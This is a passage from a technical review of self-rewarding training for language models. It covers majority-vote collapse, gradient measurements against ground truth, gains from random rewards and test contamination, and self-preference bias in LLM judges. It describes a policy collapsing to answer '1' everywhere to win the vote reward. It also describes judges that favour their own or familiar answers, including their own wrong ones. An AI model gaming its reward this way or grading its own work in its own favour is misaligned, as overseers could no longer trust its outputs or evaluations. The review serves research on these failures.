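Zuo et al. trained on only 30 AIME problems, which may be why their model did not collapse. He et al. tested the effect of dataset size by training on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems from three random starting points and got the same results.

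Shafayat and colleagues offer an explanation. On a small set of questions, the model soon answers each question the same way every time, so all its answers earn the same reward and training has nothing left to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying questions on which its answers still vary. Giving the same answer to every question is then a quick way to raise the reward on all of them, including those it has not yet seen.

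Measurements by He and colleagues support this. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the starting model, while the one trained on 512 problems drifted about twice as far. They think the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

Training on a small set of problems can avoid collapse even when the majority answers used as labels are wrong. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, every label was wrong, yet the model did not collapse and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. Experiments with deliberately uninformative rewards help explain how training on wrong labels can improve accuracy.

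The safe size for the training set probably depends on the model and the problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained on 919 AIME problems for ten passes without a collapse, but their model was larger and was specialised for mathematics. Training on a small set is safe largely because the model soon stops learning from it, so the model can't keep improving this way.

### Which models can learn from their own votes

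Most of the gains so far come from Qwen models on mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on a wider range of tasks, including science questions and puzzles about graphs (networks of connected points). They trained on 1,024 questions when using agreement or confidence as the reward.

Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority voting, in both mathematics and science. The other models failed, though Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while before collapsing after 500 steps, as it settled on a single output. They failed even though the researchers had made the task easier by using the correct answers to choose the questions. Each model answered every question 16 times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right at least once but not every time. Developers without the correct answers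 could not remove the questions that a model never solves, on which any majority answer is wrong.

The share of wrong labels does not fully explain these failures. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained on ground truth but replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is the kind of error a vote makes. The Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the labels were wrong, while the Llama models began to do worse at 50%. These labels stayed fixed during training, whereas a vote changes with the model. If the model starts to favour one answer, the vote will favour it too, which may be why tolerable errors turn into a collapse.

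Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty did worse than voting and led to collapse in every setting. It was stable in the comparison of the five rewards by He and colleagues, but the length of training may explain the difference. That comparison covered a single pass through about 17,000 questions, or some 270 steps. Rahman and colleagues trained for more than 500 steps on a much smaller set, so the model saw each question about 30 times. Neither result suggests that self-certainty can replace ground truth.

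Rahman and colleagues also used another language model to check whether the reasoning in a response supported its final answer. When trained on only eight mathematics problems with ground truth, the Llama model reached a high reward sooner than the Qwen models, but its reasoning more often failed to support its correct answers. This suggests that it was memorising answers. Its responses were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain its failure.

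### Attempts to prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and chose the training step with the highest accuracy on them. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to keep most of the gain. However, early stopping doesn't let the model improve any further, and choosing the step this way reintroduces some ground-truth labels.

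They also tried fixed labels, having the starting model vote once on every question and then training the policy on the stored answers. Training was much more stable, and the final model was about as good as one trained on votes that kept changing. In this experiment, updating the judge along with the policy added little accuracy, contrary to the hope that the two would improve together.

Training can still collapse when the labels are frozen. He et al. collected votes on 1,024 questions once, then made 1,024 updates without sampling new answers. The model came to agree perfectly with the stored votes, but its accuracy on all three tests fell to zero. They report no matching run with ground-truth labels, so the extreme training schedule, rather than the votes, may have caused the collapse.

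Training on easier questions also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model's answers agreed most often, which can be identified without ground truth. Over three passes, the model did not collapse, and it did about as well as a model trained on all of DAPO with ground truth. Qwen3-14B-Base was also stable on the same questions. In a similar run on the third of DAPO that the starting model most often got right, which takes ground truth to identify, the voting reward soon levelled off at around 0.9 and left the model little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues caution that longer training on easy questions could still cause a collapse.

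Other researchers have tried to make the vote more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and using negative labels to steer the model away from other answers. In the opening example, a strict agreement threshold would reject 24, which won with only six of 16 votes. The paper also describes RESTRAIN, which gives weight to several candidate answers instead of only the winner and penalises responses in which the model has low confidence.

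Such filters work best against uncertain votes, but the worst failures occur when the model is certain. A filter that requires 60% agreement will accept a wrong answer that appears in 11 of 16 samples. It will also accept the boxed 1 from a collapsed model, because every sample gives that answer.

In Co-Reward, as He and colleagues describe it, the model answers both a question and a rephrased version of it. An answer earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original and another for matching the majority answer to the rephrased version. This should expose mistakes that depend on the wording, but it would not expose a misconception that produces the same wrong answer under both wordings. A model that answers 1 to every question would also still earn both points.

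*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses popular wrong answers by using an outside tool to correct the vote, so the reward no longer comes from the model alone.

Rahman and colleagues changed the starting model instead of the reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Base on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning and correct final answers, and it then improved modestly in reinforcement learning with majority voting as the reward. The gains were much larger when they first trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. If the example solutions left out the reasoning, majority voting did not help, even after the extra mathematical text. It also did not improve Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Meta's standard instruction-tuned version.

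These results are consistent with how long DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained without collapsing, since it had also learned from reasoning examples. But the researchers had kept only examples whose final answers were correct, so the model had received a lot of ground truth before it began to train on its own votes.

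## Gradient measurements and control rewards: where the gains come from

Training a model on its own majority votes sometimes makes it more accurate than those votes were, even though a majority vote can only return the answer the model already gives most often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites a result of Zuo and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Training raised the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 64 votes per question, from 66.4% to 85.2%, and the trained model's single answers were right more often than the initial majority had been. One possible explanation is that right votes on some questions improve the answers to others. Another is that the model could already solve these problems, and almost any training would have brought out that ability.

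### Comparing two updates on the same answers

In GRPO, each question contributes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change every weight in the model to earn more reward on that question. The update adds up the gradients for a batch of questions. Majority-vote and ground-truth rewards give the same gradient when the majority answer is right, so the two updates differ only because of questions where it is wrong.

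*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measures how much this difference matters in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Each model wrote 16 answers to each of several hundred mathematics problems, and the researchers stored a compressed gradient for every answer. A reward only changes how much each answer's gradient counts, so they could calculate the update any reward would have produced from the same answers.

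The cosine of the angle between two updates measures how closely their directions agree, from 1 for identical through 0 for unrelated to −1 for opposite. Even two ground-truth updates from different questions don't agree perfectly, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine between ground-truth updates from two separate halves of the questions was 0.842. It was 0.834 between a vote update on one half and a ground-truth update on the other, and 0.831 between vote updates from the two halves. Dividing 0.834 by the square root of 0.842 × 0.831 gives a corrected cosine of 0.997, which estimates how closely vote and ground-truth updates would agree with unlimited questions.

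The corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). The Llama estimates are less precise, and the 95% interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct extends down to 0.92, an angle of about 23 degrees.

### Why unrelated errors cancel and shared errors do not

Call the ground-truth update T and the vote update V. The researchers split V into two parts:

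V = (1 − s)T + M.

Here s is the shrinkage, the share of the ground-truth step that is missing from the vote-based step, and M is the misdirection, which is perpendicular to T. Shrinkage only shortens the step, much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes its direction.

Whether misdirection matters depends on how the errors add up. Ground-truth gradients have a direction in common, so once the batch is large, their sum grows almost in proportion to the number of questions. The sum of unrelated errors grows only with the square root of that number, so it shrinks relative to the summed gradient. Similarly, a person who takes 100 steps in random directions ends up only about 10 steps from the start.

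Let m be the length of M divided by the length of T. For a batch of B questions, of which a share ε have a wrong majority answer,

m² = ε × (e²/g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

The typical length of one question's error is e, and the typical length of its ground-truth gradient is g. The average alignment between different questions is ρₑ for the errors and ρ_g for the ground-truth gradients, where 0 means unrelated. The table gives m when 30% of the votes are wrong, e equals g, and ρ_g is 0.02.

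| Questions per update | m if errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0) | m if errors are shared (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors shrink towards nothing as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong. With shared errors, m never falls below 0.30.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment of ground-truth gradients was 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the vote errors it was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. A possible explanation comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Qwen2.5-3B answered each MATH-500 question 64 times. Its very frequent answers were mostly right, and wrong labels came largely from moderately frequent answers. Votes therefore seem to go wrong mainly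 where the model is undecided, and there is no obvious reason for these mistakes to all push the weights in the same direction.

A wrong vote also has little effect on its own question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09–0.38% of the change in the model's output on that question for the two Qwen3 models. The figure was 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64 questions. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 usable questions with a wrong majority. The researchers estimated that the vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

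In a batch of only eight questions, a question's own share rises to 3–10% for the Qwen3 models and 30% for the Llama model. This fits He and colleagues' findings that training on one question mostly entrenched the answer the model already preferred, and that models collapsed fastest when each question had its own update.

### Thirty per cent wrong, in two ways

To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern, the researchers flipped some of the correct labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers. In one version they chose the flips at random, and in the other they marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right.

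| Labels flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With 30% random flips, a right answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The difference is 0.4 instead of 1, so the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its size, which slows training. The 1.04 is a rough figure because two updates with that many flips agreed too poorly for the researchers to calculate an interval. The length rule made about as many errors, but it turned the update slightly away from the ground truth.

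Rewards that favour one kind of answer on every question also fell short. Self-certainty, adjusted for answer length, had a corrected cosine of 0.94–0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76–0.79 on the Llama models. A third-party reward model trained on preferences reached 0.98, even though its errors were at least as strongly shared as those of the length rule, so the damage doesn't depend only on how strongly errors are shared. Much of the reward model's error probably lay along the ground-truth direction, where it could change the size of the step but not its direction.

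The researchers did not test written grades. A judge that prefers long answers regardless of the question would make the same error across many questions, and larger batches would not remove it.

### Where the match with ground truth ends

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once on votes and once on ground truth. After 20 steps, they tested the vote-trained model on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were among the training questions. The starting model's majority answer had been wrong on 66 of these problems. Training corrected 13 of them (20%), whereas drawing new samples would have changed about 7% by chance. Only 3 of the 68 correct majority answers became wrong.

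Training with ground truth still produced a better model. On the full MATH-500, majority accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with ground truth. Voting produced nine-tenths of the ground-truth gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. When the batch was doubled to 512 questions, the gap was similar after ten steps, though the margin of error was wide.

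The gap may come from errors that accumulate across steps. The average cosine between vote errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for ground-truth gradients. Over the nine steps measured, the vote errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

Twenty steps is also too short a run to reveal much about collapse, which usually took far longer in the runs of Shafayat and colleagues and He and colleagues. A model that answers 1 to every question makes the same mistake everywhere, so its errors must have become shared at some point during training.

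The match also depends on using votes from the current model. At step 20, the starting model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's (right on 33% of questions, against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the ground-truth step, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. Shafayat and colleagues nevertheless trained an equally good model on votes collected once at the start, so smaller steps don't necessarily lead to a worse result.

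An update that matches the ground-truth update also doesn't guarantee improvement. The corrected cosine for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was about 1, yet Rahman and colleagues found that training on votes did not help this model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lists another experiment in which training on votes raised the model's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 56.2% to 59.1%, while training on ground truth raised it to 60.4%. When training on ground truth improves a model so little, an update in the same direction can't improve it much either.

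### Gains from coin tosses

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. The first version of the paper compared this with several other rewards.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Using the required format | 13.8 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Matching an incorrect label | 24.1 |
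| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Ground truth | 29.1 |

Voting gained 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards did. Without the random run, readers would naturally have credited the whole gain to the votes. Zuo and colleagues reported their jump in majority accuracy for the same model on the same benchmark, so the votes may not explain all of that jump either.

In the gradient measurements, the random reward's cosine with ground truth stayed near zero at every batch size, so votes do contain information that coin tosses lack. But the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base only with rewards from votes and ground truth, so nobody knows how many of the 13 corrected majorities a random reward would also have corrected.

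Random rewards favour no answer on average. Shao and colleagues attribute their effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a set factor, often 1.2. A token with a probability of 50% reaches this limit at 60%. A token at 85% would reach it only at 102%, so the limit never applies. Random updates can therefore raise the probabilities of tokens the model already favours with less restriction, which strengthens its habits. For example, Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code without running it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the same rewards.

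### Memorised tests and dormant skills

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to contamination, the presence of test questions in the model's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Qwen also completed six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the set on which Zuo and colleagues had reported a gain of about eight problems.

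*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) asks why a model that had memorised the test did not do better before training. Wu and colleagues found part of the answer in the prompt. The standard chat format, which the base model had not learned to use, made its initial accuracy look much too low. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose reported starting scores differ from official or standardised results.

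To rule out memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They conclude that contamination, not the model's mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it. Random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training broke down. Random rewards did not help the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test. This suggests that memorised questions are not enough for random rewards to work,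 but they could still matter, since the Llama model's predecessors had probably seen MATH-500 too.

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They define damage as the credit that right answers should have received but did not. With 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, but it is also 1.75 if only two are right. In every case, the expected damage equals all the credit that correct rewards would have given the right answers. The formula can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

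The latest evidence suggests that the gains come from skills a model already has but seldom uses. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains on newly generated problems, which no model could have memorised. They compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training on more task-focused text had begun. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. On answers written by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. On answers written by the earlier version, they gained 4.5 and 0.6 respectively.

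In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the accuracy of a later OLMo-2 version still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Random tokens can't have taught the model any mathematics, so training must have brought out an ability it already had.

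Such figures describe only the best run. One run of the first experiment went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in that group was 4.5 points. A developer would need known answers to find the best run, so the averages better show what random rewards can do alone. The averages are also easier to reconcile with the unstable training that Wu and colleagues saw. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) still treats the cause as an open question, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a contest held after the Qwen2.5 models came out.

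This matters for the corrected majorities too. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* checks that MATH-500 barely overlaps with its training questions, but not whether Qwen3-4B-Base had seen the benchmark in pretraining. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3 models show signs of memorisation similar to Qwen2.5's.

### Coverage before and after training

Even ground-truth training may mostly make existing skills more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on ground truth in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more questions when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, where one correct answer was enough, the base models caught up and then solved more. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights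 was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Average accuracy can rise while coverage falls because coverage includes questions the model rarely solves. Suppose a model solves each of two questions in 2% of its attempts. With 256 attempts at each question, it has a 99% chance of solving each at least once. If training raises the first success rate to 60% and lowers the second to 0.1%, average accuracy rises from 2% to 30%, but the chance of solving the second question at least once in 256 attempts drops to 23%.

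Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' coverage, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely. Training on solutions from a stronger model did raise coverage, but those solutions bring in outside knowledge.

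Training on ground-truth rewards can sometimes take a model beyond what its starting version could do. On the new arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues found that after this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on average than the best of 16 answers from the starting model, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. The best of 16 answers is much easier to beat than the best of the hundreds that Yue and colleagues drew, and the reward gave partial credit for close answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can also take a model beyond what its base version can do.

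### Which limits the gains pass

Voting-based rewards clearly raise models above their starting single-answer accuracy. Random rewards can do the same in some models, so exceeding that accuracy is poor evidence that a model learned anything from its own judgement.

When the judge is a vote, it scores the majority answer highest, so initial majority accuracy and the accuracy of the judge's picks are the same limit. Zuo and colleagues exceeded this limit, but with a model that had apparently memorised much of the test and gained 21 points from random rewards. In the Qwen3-4B-Base run, the judge improved somewhat, with majority-vote accuracy rising by 2.6 points (95% interval 0.5 to 4.7). On the hardest problems, though, the trained model's single answers were right 37% of the time, below the starting model's majority accuracy of 50%.

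None of these experiments shows a model exceeding its initial coverage by training on votes. They also provide no evidence about the human-label ceiling, because they compare votes with correct answers instead of human preferences.

The two explanations can both be true. Wrong votes can cancel out across a batch, so training on votes moves a model in nearly the same direction as training on ground truth. If training on ground truth mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already sometimes do, matching it for 20 steps doesn't require new abilities. It is still unclear how much the votes contribute beyond bringing out skills the model already has. To find out, researchers would have to train several model families on votes, ground truth and random rewards, and test them on problems written after the models' release.

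## Bias tests: do models favour their own answers, and does training make it worse?

A judge's unrelated errors largely cancel out over many questions, but an error it repeats on every question does not. One closely studied example of a repeated error is self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to score its own answers, or answers like them, higher than they deserve.

### Telling a bias from a deserved preference

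Suppose a model judges its own answers against another model's on 100 questions and prefers its own 70 times. This shows bias only if fewer than 70 of its answers were actually better, so researchers need a way to establish the true number without relying on the judge's choices.

Human votes suit open-ended requests, but people often disagree when two answers are close. Ground truth shows which answer is right, but only for questions with definite answers, and it can't rank two answers that are both right or both wrong. A panel of outside language models can compare answers to any request cheaply, but may have biases of its own.

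Poor judgement can also look like bias. A judge that picks at random will choose its own answer in about 50 of 100 comparisons. If its answer was better in only 8 of them, it seems to favour itself by about 42 points, although it has no preference. If its answer was better in 92, it seems to be biased against itself by the same amount. A bias score therefore means little without evidence that the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

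### Do models recognise their own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 2,000 news articles. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model. In separate tests, the model had to pick the better summary and the one it had written. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

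GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from people's but not from those of the two stronger models. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test on short fables in which GPT-4 did worse than chance, so a model's ability to recognise its own writing may depend on the kind of text.

All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative came from a person. The study had no human ratings to show whether the models' own summaries were better, but the models' judgements can be compared with each other. If two unbiased models judge the same pairs of summaries, one from each model, the rates at which they prefer their own should add up to 100%. For every pair of models, the sum was higher, which suggests a bias towards their own summaries. A model could show this bias without recognising its own writing, for example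 if it both writes and prefers long summaries.

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognition causes the preference by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised recognition accuracy above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or readability, showed the same relationship between recognition accuracy and preference. The researchers also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as theirs. On the other set, and for Llama 2 on both, the swap made no clear difference.

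The label test shows that a claim of authorship can sway some judges. The fine-tuning evidence is weaker, because fine-tuning also made the models generally more confident in their choices. If a model already leaned slightly towards its own summaries in both tests, greater confidence would raise both scores without one causing the other. Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation does not prove causation.

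### Human votes and a taste for familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the judgements of eight language models with human votes on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two models. When voters had preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they had preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest bias among the eight judges. For three of the others, the difference was slightly negative, which means that they undervalued their own answers.

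That figure probably makes GPT-4 look more biased than it was. Excluding ties, voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs (88%), and GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 (90%). By this count, it favoured itself by only 2 percentage points. The measure by Wataoka and colleagues is much higher because voters preferred the other answer so rarely that a modest number of disagreements makes up a large share of those cases. GPT-4 disagreed with the voters 268 times. Even if those disagreements had split evenly, so that GPT-4 chose its own answers exactly as often as voters did, its bias score would have been 0.41.

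The study's more useful result for self-judging loops is about perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token was the same as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by how much they differed in perplexity. Most judges tended to choose the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer, and four of the six judges the researchers could test did so more strongly than people. For these four, the tendency was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Later Llama models, which had no answers of their own in the dataset, also favoured predictable text more than people did. This suggests that models' apparent preference for their own answers may be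 a preference for familiar text.

The evidence on familiarity leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, because OpenAI does not release the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. Some of the models that favoured familiar text, such as oasst-pythia-12b, showed almost no preference for their own answers. Familiarity may therefore explain only part of self-preference.

### Ground truth: when the preference is deserved

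*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each of eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged its own answers against those of the same seven other models.

More accurate models preferred their own answers more often, but they were usually right to do so. When only one of the two answers was correct and the judge chose its own, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B were right about 97% of the time on mathematics problems and between 81% and 89% of the time on the other two tests. Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest at mathematics, was right in only 52% of such cases on the mathematics problems, so it often chose its own wrong answer over a correct one.

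When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong answer with a correct one, it preferred its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 74% of the time on general knowledge. Llama-3.2-3B did so 33% and 30% of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to prefer their own answer when it is wrong.

The 86% figure is less reliable than it appears because it gives equal weight to all seven opponents. Against the five weakest, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time, but those results are probably based on very few problems, since a weak model seldom solves a problem that a strong one gets wrong. Against the two strongest, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, it chose its own wrong answer about half the time.

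The design also cannot show that authorship matters. A judge that made a mistake when answering may make the same mistake when judging, whoever wrote the answer. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the judge the same wrong solution in another model's wording. The cause hardly matters in a self-judging loop, because the wrong answer gets a high reward either way.

### Outside judges and pairs of equal quality

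*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's preferences on open-ended requests with those of a panel of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The bias score is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the panel prefers the judge's answer. In a check on 100 requests, the panel preferred one model's answers 66% of the time and people preferred them 63% of the time, but the panel and people agreed on only 74 of the requests.

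At least one model slightly undervalued its own answers relative to the panel. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its answers to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's 54.5% of the time. Without the panel's figure, Qwen's 52.3% would look like a slight bias towards its own answers.

Small models had much higher bias scores than large ones. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1 for the 14B version. *Beyond the Surface* takes this as evidence that larger models are less biased. But the 0.5B model will lose most comparisons with a 70B model, so picking the winners by coin toss would also give it a score of around 40. The results show that small models judge their own answers poorly, which matters for a self-rewarding loop, but they don't show that small models favour themselves.

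In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (April 2026) tried to remove differences in answer quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of 10. Answers within a quarter of a point counted as equal. Each model then compared its own answers with equally rated ones from other models. A choice counted only if the model made it again when the order of the two answers was swapped.

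As a baseline, the researchers had the same judge compare two equally good answers by other models and recorded how often it chose the one they had designated beforehand. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answers 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. In all, eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias.

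Yang and colleagues also tested whether the judges could pick the better answer in 100 pairs with a large difference in quality. Thirteen of the twenty judges did so at least 80% of the time. Ten of these thirteen were still biased: six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, and four disfavoured them by more than 8. The other three were close to neutral.

The study's measure of bias combines the effect of authorship with that of general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. The baseline was meant to remove these tastes, but they average out in it because any other model's answer can be the designated one. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer and always writes the longest one. It would choose its own answer every time against a baseline of 50%, giving a bias of 50 points even though authorship played no part in its choices.

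### What cancels when every answer comes from the same model

All these tests compare a model's answers with answers from other sources. In most self-judging loops, the judge chooses among answers from the same policy, so every answer has the same author. The table shows the effect on two invented answers with quality scores out of 10. The judge adds either 1 point to each answer for authorship or up to 1 point for typical phrasing, which gives answer A 0.1 points and answer B 0.9.

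| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7.0 | 6.5 | A |
| With the authorship bonus | 8.0 | 7.5 | A |
| With the bonus for typical phrasing | 7.1 | 7.4 | B |

The authorship bonus does not affect training, because neither DPO nor GRPO responds to a bonus that all the answers share. The bonus for typical phrasing raises the worse answer's score above the better one's, so training teaches the policy to write more like the worse answer.

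A confidence reward is designed to favour phrasing to which the model assigns high probability. When the judge writes grades instead, this preference is a side effect, and it may reinforce itself if the policy and judge share weights, because training makes the favoured phrasing more probable and therefore more familiar to the judge. The effect should fade once all the answers are phrased alike and get the same bonus, but by then the policy has lost much of its variety.

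An equal authorship bonus still does harm in some loops. If developers train on every answer that scores at least 7, the bonus lets answer B into the training set. It can also crowd grades at the top of the scale, as the upward drift did in the meta-judge experiment.

The bonus matters most when the judge compares the policy's answers with human ones. A human answer worth 7.2 would beat answer B on merit but lose to it by 0.3 points after the bonus. A loop that mixed both kinds of answer could discard the better human examples. The study by Panickssery and colleagues gives some reason for concern. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person, although some of the human summaries may really have been worse.

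A similar problem arises in evaluation when the evaluator is related to one of the models. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare a Llama model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's in their self-rewarding experiments. If GPT-4 favours text from related models, the Llama model's win rates were too low. But if training had made the Llama model's phrasing more like GPT-4's, part of the rise in win rates between rounds would reflect that resemblance rather than better answers. Yang and colleagues list this preference for related models among the effects their method does not separate from self-preference.

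### Repeated refinement

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied what happens when a model repeatedly revises its own answer. At each step, the model criticises its latest answer, rewrites it, and keeps the new version only if it gives that version a higher score. The model's weights do not change. The researchers define bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the answers.

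The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. Most tests replaced human scores with an automatic measure that compares translations with reference versions. For Yoruba, a graduate student also scored 50 translations from each of three models before and after ten revisions.

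| Model | Bias before revision (points) | Bias after ten revisions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
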